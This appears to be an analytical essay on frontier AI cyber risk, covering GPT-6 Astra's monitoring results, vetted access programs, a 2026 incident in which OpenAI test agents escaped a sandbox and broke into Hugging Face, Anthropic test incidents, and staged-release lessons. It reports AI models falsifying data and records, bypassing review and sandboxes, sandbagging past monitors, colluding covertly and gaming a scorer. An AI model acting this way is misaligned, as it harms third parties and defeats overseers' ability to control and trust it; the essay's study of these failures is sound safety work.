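Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, finds OpenAI's praise of Astra as the better-behaved model unintentionally comical given these results. The comparison is accurate. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But improving on Sol is a weak standard for a Critical model. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. In one flagged case, Astra rewrote a deployment script that allowed only reviewed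 code to go live, so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

Apollo was more cautious about its own results, concluding that low rates of misbehavior were not strong evidence in either direction. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting.

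OpenAI's second line of defense is a monitor that checks Astra's written reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. Because it runs alongside the model, harm can occur before the monitor responds, and it cannot pause some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface. Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol because it often writes down less of its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a forbidden target, a monitor with access to everything Astra did caught every successful attack, but one with access only to its reasoning missed many once Astra had information about the monitoring.

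A model that deliberately does badly on a test is harder still to detect. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on coding tasks and hide it, the first layer of the company's production monitoring detected only 2.1% of cases. Nothing suggests that Astra does this without instructions. But release decisions depend on test results, and OpenAI admits it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance. The evidence that Astra's safeguards limit misuse is therefore better than the evidence that they would contain Astra itself.

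### AISI's test in December

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December, reports a test of what Astra can do without its cyber safeguards. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that the original Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

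The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

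AISI's result supports the Critical rating and shows the danger if the safeguards fail. It does not show how well they work, because AISI had turned them off. At $50 a run, computing costs would stop almost nobody who had a copy without safeguards, and the original Astra had been on sale for three months by then.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

OpenAI expected Astra's protections to cause more friction at launch than it intends them to in the long run. The monitors could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, especially when an agent had been running for a long time. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could review an interrupted task and sometimes resume it, while tasks run through the API stopped.

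Security work suffered most. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had already been complaining about refusals. OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a program with two levels of access for approved users. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically to find and exploit flaws. When Astra launched, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue.

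OpenAI measured how often the models completed two kinds of security task with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defenses | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

For someone without approval, Astra was no better than its predecessor at either task, even though the underlying model was more capable. With Blue, both models completed every task in the test that involved finding, analyzing or patching flaws. Most defenders need help with these tasks, so Blue probably provides most of the defensive benefit at much less risk than Red.

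### GPT-5.6-Cyber

Some professional work remains off limits even with Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

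One request was for a program that would get past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt the cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, and the other three versions refused. A company might want such a program to test its own employees' laptops, and a thief might want it to take over their accounts.

The 95.0% figure measures willingness more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits but did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. On ExploitBench, Sol with Blue did best under the standard step limit. The Next Web concludes that GPT-5.6-Cyber is better at the narrow offensive task but not at every related task. The model may add little for a company that mainly wants to find and fix flaws in its own systems.

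OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from misuse and from the model's own misbehavior, but argued that defenders needed them before attackers used AI on a large scale. This argument rests almost entirely on urgency. OpenAI considered its controls good enough to launch GPT-5.6-Cyber, though some protections were not yet in place. It did not require hardware security keys for individual accounts until September 1, three weeks after the launch, and it promised improved monitoring "in the coming weeks" and a system card at a later date.

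The Next Web attributes the contrast with Astra to OpenAI's ratings. The company had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High and could not rule out that Astra was Critical. But the rating describes what a model can do, and the danger also depends on how easily someone can get it to do harm. A criminal could find a High model that completes 95% of advanced requests more useful than a Critical model that refuses nearly all of them. A single threshold does not account for this difference, so each release needs its own assessment of both the model and the people who will have it.

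OpenAI has listed what defenders gained from GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its researchers used the model to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, that could be combined in an attack, and Google issued a fix. They also found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could give an attacker greater privileges. But OpenAI's own staff made these discoveries, which did not require giving anyone else the model. The case for customer access depends on work that OpenAI cannot do itself, such as examining private code or testing a company's own network. There is less public evidence about that work. In a testimonial that OpenAI chose to publish, an executive at the security firm SpecterOps said the model had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not managed after weeks of intermittent effort.

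### GPT-6 Cyber and rare failures

OpenAI gave customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model that it also rated Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) notes that, besides belonging to Red, each organization needed separate approval for this model and had to enforce a second login check for its staff.

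In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity and soon began fixing. These are OpenAI's figures, but Mozilla's ratings and fixes give some outside support to the Firefox result.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) says the model was trained to stay within the limits researchers set. Even a very low failure rate matters in security work, because defenders run such models thousands of times. AISI found that Astra, the model OpenAI adapted to make GPT-6 Cyber, broke explicit limits in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. GPT-6 Cyber's extra training may have lowered that rate, so the following figures are an illustration and not an estimate for GPT-6 Cyber.

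| Runs | Expected violations at 0.4% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 500 | 2 | 87% |
| 1,724 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

The last row represents a project as large as OpenAI's Linux test, with one run for each flaw. Because the rate is based on only two failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%, which would mean between 1 and 25 violations in such a project. However, AISI designed its test to encourage violations, and most ordinary runs would encourage them less.

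To keep the chance of any violation in 1,724 runs below 5%, the violation rate would have to be under about 1 in 34,000 runs. A developer would need roughly 100,000 test runs without a single failure to be reasonably confident of that. Testing alone is unlikely to provide that confidence for every kind of work, so users have to assume the model will occasionally exceed its limits and make sure it can't reach anything important when it does.

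OpenAI sensibly advises customers to keep the model in an isolated environment away from production systems and the open internet, test the boundaries regularly, and specify which systems the model may touch. It also offers auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. When it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI required individuals to use hardware keys but only "strongly" encouraged customers to use auto-review in Codex. It controlled who used the model more strictly than what the model could do once running. Auto-review or an equivalent check should also be compulsory for a model that may break its limits without any malicious user.

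### Can vetting replace refusals?

OpenAI's approach makes sense because a refusal depends mostly on the content of the request, and a professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. Vetting adds information that the request doesn't contain. An approved user also has a known name and employer, and a contract they could lose. OpenAI can watch a limited number of these accounts more closely than the general public.

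One objection is that identity checks only move the risk. Instead of tricking the model, an attacker can steal an approved account, recruit someone who has one, or apply under a false pretext. OpenAI recognizes part of this problem, since its threat model for Astra includes compromised accounts and approved users who go beyond their permitted work. Such an attacker may meet little further resistance, because a stolen account with GPT-5.6-Cyber gives access to nearly everything at once, without the need to defeat public safeguards repeatedly.

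Hardware keys work well against one of these routes, the theft of passwords. A key is a small device that the user needs at login, and it won't work on a fake website, so a criminal who has tricked someone out of a password still can't get in. Keys don't stop an employee from misusing an account, and they may not help if malicious software takes over a computer after its owner has logged in. They also wouldn't have stopped an insider from sharing access, as may have happened with Mythos Preview.

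Moving the risk can still reduce it, but how much depends on the size of the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Red has 500 accounts and each has a 0.1% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a year. The chance that at least one does is 39%. If hardware keys cut the risk per account to 0.01%, that chance falls to 5%, but if OpenAI then expands the program to 5,000 accounts, it rises to 39% again. OpenAI wants to reach trusted defenders everywhere, so to keep the overall risk from rising, its checks on each account have to improve at least as fast as the number of accounts grows.

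Vetting works best as an addition to other safeguards. Blue follows that approach, since Astra with Blue still completes only 3.5% of the most advanced requests. Red removes most of the protection that refusals provide. This is easier to justify for a few security teams with a specific need, close monitoring and isolated machines than for every organization that can pass an identity check.

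## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, during a test of how dangerous they were, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to do this. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, safeguards blocked their requests. The case supports both those who want stronger safeguards before a model is used and those who say safeguards hinder defenders.

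### From a test to another company's servers

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve secret data as proof. OpenAI ran it with the usual blocks on cyber requests switched off, in a sandbox without direct internet access. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards on. The other, an internal research model, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and work in teams, and never meant to release it.

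According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving each other notes in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand what the notes meant. On June 27 an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

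Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

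OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had been looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the models were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The models had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack on Hugging Face served no purpose.

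Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and declined to join. Others recognized this but carried on, including one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. Another agent waited until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorization.

### The damage and the detection

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a few other organizations' accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

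Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an outside post-mortem, wrote for the security training organization SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real attack tools. He also relayed Hugging Face's statement that the intruders took no user data. That statement is hard to accept in full, because OpenAI's later report describes agents downloading a private file from a user's account and copying some private data into public datasets. The files it names belonged to cybersecurity tests, so the harm to users was probably small.

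Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several weak signals. By July 16 the company had contained the attack and disclosed it, without knowing who was behind it. On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, because agents were by then breaking into its research systems. It traced the Hugging Face attack to its models on July 20, nine days after the first break-in, and said so publicly the next day.

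### Why vetting would not have helped

Only OpenAI's staff were using the models, and they wanted a test result. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said after OpenAI came forward that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent," according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Limiting access to approved users screens out people with bad intentions, but OpenAI's staff had none. An honest security team could cause the same kind of intrusion by giving an approved model a hard task and a network connection.

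The incident also complicates the advice to test more before release. A developer has to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what the model can do, so more testing means a dangerous model runs for longer without them. During that time, the interim safeguards are the sandbox and the people monitoring it. OpenAI's sandbox failed, and the people monitoring it had enough warning to intervene but did not.

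Delaying a release would not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model that drove it. The precautionary lesson concerns the earlier decision of when to give a model tools, a long time to work and a possible route to other systems. US law may not address this earlier stage soon. Two members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the bill requires developers to report serious events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." It would therefore probably not require them to report an intrusion like this one.

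### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations during tests, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. Irregular, the outside lab that also tested Astra, had built all the tests. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

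| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analyzed in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
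| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The first of these incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything, so Hugging Face's quick detection may be the exception. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that a Meta model also hacked an outside system after a testing company's configuration mistake.

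Anthropic's view of its incidents became less favorable as it learned more. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, and was somewhat reassured that the research model had decided to stop. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the evidence of a real network was stronger, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic judged that the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and pursued their tasks recklessly.

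The revised view is more convincing because the first relied largely on what the models had said they believed. The configuration mistake still matters, since Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened on a properly sealed network. The two explanations are compatible, because the mistake gave the models an opportunity and their recklessness led them to use it.

Anthropic sees important differences from OpenAI's case. Each Claude model worked alone and did not try to hide what it did, while OpenAI's agents cooperated and extensively researched how to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents successfully falsified records in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale.

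In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These figures may overstate the danger because the models said, correctly, that they thought the setting was simulated. Anthropic also considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. But some of the vetted customers with access to Mythos models do ask it to attack systems, to test their clients' defenses. These customers also use the model without the cyber classifiers that, according to Anthropic's tests, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

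A monitor that reads the model's reasoning is not a full replacement. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation misled it too. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch the behavior. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) asks outside testers to use such monitors, check that every task is solvable, and tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. When Anthropic published these rules at the end of August, it was still working on similar ones for Mythos 5 customers.

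### The responders whose requests were blocked

Hugging Face's account leaves little doubt that safeguards hindered its investigation. Its staff had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruders had done. They first sent the material, which included large amounts of real attack code, to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

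The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. With the model's help, they finished an analysis in hours that they say would usually take days.

Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost before switching models. The loss was probably modest, since the whole analysis took hours, and nothing in its account suggests that the intruders stayed longer or took more because of the refusals. A victim with no other model to turn to could have lost days. Because hosting models is its business, Hugging Face can run a large model at short notice far more easily than a hospital or a water utility could.

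The programmer Simon Willison (2026) saw the episode as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The defenders did have weaker tools than the intruder. But the intrusion came from OpenAI's own test with the safeguards switched off, so it does not show that criminals already have better models than defenders do.

The intrusion is also weak evidence for releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. The blocked models were already on sale, and their safeguards were too crude for this job. The remedy is to make the safeguards more precise or to approve defenders in advance, as OpenAI does with its programs for vetted users. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access program only after the intrusion. A company in the middle of an attack has no time to apply for access, which is why Lee and the Hugging Face team both advise choosing and testing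 an open-weight model beforehand. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) gives the same advice in the outside post-mortem it published with input from more than 50 security leaders.

Milner and Weinberger, who work at the security company Echo, argue in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have* that safeguards should consider who is asking, which systems that person controls and under what authority. They accept that a model can't just believe a user who claims to be authorized. The agent that took a stranger's "GO" for permission shows why. Safeguards of this kind therefore require the provider to verify a user's identity before the emergency.

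### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and encrypted its weights. It also paused research that used its frontier models wherever the models could run code or reach the internet, and resumed each kind of work once it was safe. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, have testers attack them and extend its monitoring.

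The pause withdrew no product, so defenders kept the tools they already had, though it may have slightly delayed their access to later models. OpenAI paused without waiting for competitors to do the same, and still released Astra in early September. The episode shows that a short pause need not be ruinous, but two weeks is too short to show that a developer could withstand a long one.

The lasting changes deal more directly with what went wrong. Monitors must now check the reasoning and actions of every model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, anyone who wanted the June test to continue would have had to show that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much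 computing power as the work being monitored. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

### The claim that ordinary safeguards would have been enough

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Six days later OpenAI went further and said it believed they "would have prevented" it. The claim rests on three sets of tests that OpenAI ran after the event:

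- Its classifiers flagged the dangerous answers that models give in ExploitGym.
- In a new version of the test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software of a public product.
- Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined from the incident.

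OpenAI calls the second and third results preliminary, and the outside researchers were not asked to check them. The results are good evidence that the safeguards would have made the intrusion much less likely, but weaker evidence that they would have prevented it. If a hundredfold reduction applied directly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would remain, and an agent that succeeded once could share that success with the rest. But so few agents might never have found each other. Auto-review can also ask the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it, and OpenAI's staff had already let a test continue after an alarm.

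OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system is newer than the incident, and OpenAI improved it using what it learned from the intrusion, so this result is weak evidence about the safeguards that existed in July.

The claim is strongest for the classifiers, because they could have stopped the hacking tasks before the agents had any reason to look for a way out. But they work by blocking material that looks like an attack, and the same kind of blocking stopped Hugging Face's responders. A developer that switches the classifiers off, whether to test a model or to let approved defenders use it fully, has to rely on isolation and on monitors that can stop the model in time.

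## Staged release of GPT-2 and CrowdStrike's unstaged update

Isolation and monitoring can fail, as they did in July, so a developer also needs to limit how far a failure spreads before anyone notices it. The usual method is a staged rollout, in which the developer releases to a small group first, watches that group for a set time, and then widens, holds or reverses the release. OpenAI took this approach with Astra's advanced security functions.

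The first group to receive an update should resemble the other users. If its members all have new computers, a fault that affects only old ones will stay hidden until the wide release. The group should also be able to cope with a failure, so office laptops are a better place to start than hospital equipment. Before the rollout starts, the developer should decide what results would stop it. Otherwise, a developer in a hurry may explain away a bad result.

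### What a clean first stage proves

Suppose people have used a product *n* times without a serious event. If each use independently has a chance *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

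The bound is 1% after 300 clean uses and 0.01% after 30,000. If 10 million people then use the product once each, a rate at the first bound would produce 100,000 serious events, and a rate at the second would produce 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the clean record is not enough to establish that.

A first stage without any harm is only weak evidence that a product has no rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 100,000, as some vaccines do, there is a 74% chance that none of the first 30,000 users will be harmed. Releasing it to ten million users would then harm about 100 of them. A week-long first stage will also miss any injury that takes a month to appear, however many people take part.

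The rule also assumes that later uses will be like the early ones, and adversaries break that assumption. A criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards during the first stage may gain more by keeping quiet until millions of people have the model. Other criminals may not have access until later. Enlarging the first group solves neither problem.

Staged release works best against faults that are common, show up quickly and do not depend on anyone's intentions. OpenAI first tried it with GPT-2, against a danger that was rare, slow to appear and dependent on people's intentions.

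### GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), it said people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

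| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Offered the two largest versions to selected research partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |

These stages differed from an ordinary staged rollout because OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model and let anyone download each one. It could not recall a version after releasing it, though it could still withhold the next. Watching people use a small model also gave OpenAI little evidence of what they would do with one twelve times as large.

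OpenAI monitored online forums where people might plan misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that some users discussed misuse but showed little technical understanding and no sign of being able to carry out their ideas. OpenAI could not monitor the most capable groups, such as state-backed hackers, this way. It also had no count of how often people used the models, since people ran the models on their own computers, so the rule of three gives no bound on the rate of misuse.

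The partners' research was more informative. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The full model's small gain over the 774-million version made OpenAI more willing to release it. OpenAI could gather this evidence about marginal risk without giving the full model to the public. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider that accurate enough to rely on alone.

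Critics thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of hype, spreading fear and making its work hard to reproduce. In *Dear OpenAI* (2019), Hugh Zhang compared the model to Photoshop and argued that people would learn to distrust fake text as they had learned to distrust doctored photographs. The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself, since nobody has traced a major campaign of abuse to it. But the warning was reasonable for the technology as a whole. OpenAI has since banned accounts that used its later models for covert propaganda.

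OpenAI also could not control how long the delay would protect the public. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original ten weeks later, by which time withholding it did little to protect the public.

The nine-month staged release of GPT-2 allowed enough time to build a detector, study how readers responded to the model's text and give other researchers a chance to prepare. Nobody could observe what determined attackers would do with the full model, because attackers did not have it yet. Waiting also did little harm, since it delayed some research but nobody urgently needed GPT-2 for protection.

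### The CrowdStrike update of July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, which runs on each machine, works inside the core of Windows, where it can monitor almost everything but a fault can crash the whole system. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the sensor at length. It also sent out frequent files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, so that the sensor could recognize new attack methods without a software update. Because these files were meant to reach customers quickly, CrowdStrike sent them to everyone at once.

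On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors two new rules for spotting attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template for these rules had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never had to look for the missing one. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, reached invalid memory and crashed Windows.

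Several checks missed the mismatch:

- CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- The program that checked new rules assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template with a sample rule, but did not run each later rule through the sensor's own code before release.
- The sensor did not check whether the entry it was about to read existed.

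Rules based on the template had also worked on customers' machines for months, but none of those uses touched the faulty field. The number of uses relevant to this fault was therefore zero, even though the enormous number of clean uses looks like excellent evidence under the rule of three.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a company that insures against technology outages, put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies at $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

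CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it, but many others crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the release.

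The update was also less urgent than its speed suggests. The preliminary review describes it as a routine one meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It was not a response to an attack in progress. CrowdStrike had a good argument for being able to send some rules within minutes, but it used the same procedure for rules that could have waited a few hours.

### What a 1% first stage would have spared

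Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of the machines that crashed and waited for the results before sending it to the rest. About 85,000 machines would have crashed, and 8,415,000 would have been spared.

This estimate assumes that the first group would have crashed at the same rate as the others and that CrowdStrike would have noticed in time. The crashes should have been easy to notice, since tens of thousands of sensors would have stopped reporting within an hour or so. But if the system had widened the release automatically after ten minutes, with nobody checking, the first stage might have prevented almost none of the crashes.

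The estimate also assumes that the first stage would have reached only machines that were online during those 78 minutes. If that stage had lasted long enough to reach twice as many, about 170,000 machines would have crashed, and more than 8.3 million would still have been spared.

Even a first group of 1% was larger than necessary to catch this fault. The file crashed machines so reliably that a trial on a handful of ordinary Windows computers in CrowdStrike's own offices would probably have been enough. Large first groups are useful for catching faults that affect only some machines. For example, a company needs about 30,000 machines to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that crashes one machine in 10,000.

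Afterward, CrowdStrike added the missing checks and began testing every new rule. It now sends rules to a small group first and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step and rolling the rules back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new rules.

### The emergency PHP fixes of October 2026

CrowdStrike could have staged its update with little downside because the file did not repair a flaw that attackers could use. A security patch is harder to stage safely because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), from the University of Texas security center UT Austin RSOC, describes a recent example. WordPress, the software behind many websites, published an emergency patch on July 17, 2026, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later. If WordPress had given the patch to 1% of its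 users and waited a day, attackers could have studied that copy while the other 99% were still unprotected.

The maintainers of PHP, a programming language that by some estimates more than 70% of websites use, tried another kind of first stage. They gave the fix privately to the organizations that package PHP for users, so that all of them could publish it at the same time. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how this plan failed.

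The PHP security team's excessive caution delayed a fix for two flaws. An outside audit had found one of them in 2024, but nobody then knew how to use it to take control of a server. The team feared that a fix would break existing websites or require changes to many add-ons, and it repeatedly started and abandoned the work. On August 11, 2026, after reviews with AI tools, the security firm Calif reported that the flaws were much more dangerous than the team had thought. OpenAI and two security companies found the same flaws. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, then made the fix its top priority.

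Rumors appeared on social media two days before the release. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. Early on October 21, Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the fix in advance, published it before anyone else. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. The foundation released the official patches that day, one day ahead of schedule, and said it could not have released them sooner because the fix was still being packaged.

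Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified moving early. Eric L. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports do not hold up. There was some evidence of attacks, since Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the patches. But attempts do not show that anyone broke in, and the foundation found no working attack code among the versions circulating online the evening before the release.

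Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, they were a reason to release the patch to everyone sooner. By publishing alone, Chainguard protected its own customers a few hours earlier but increased the danger for everyone else. A private first stage for a patch depends on all its members keeping it secret, so any one of them can end that stage by publishing.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that website operators spent October 21 finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to confirm that it had worked. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Taking a site offline is a crude interim safeguard, but the owner can reverse it at any time.

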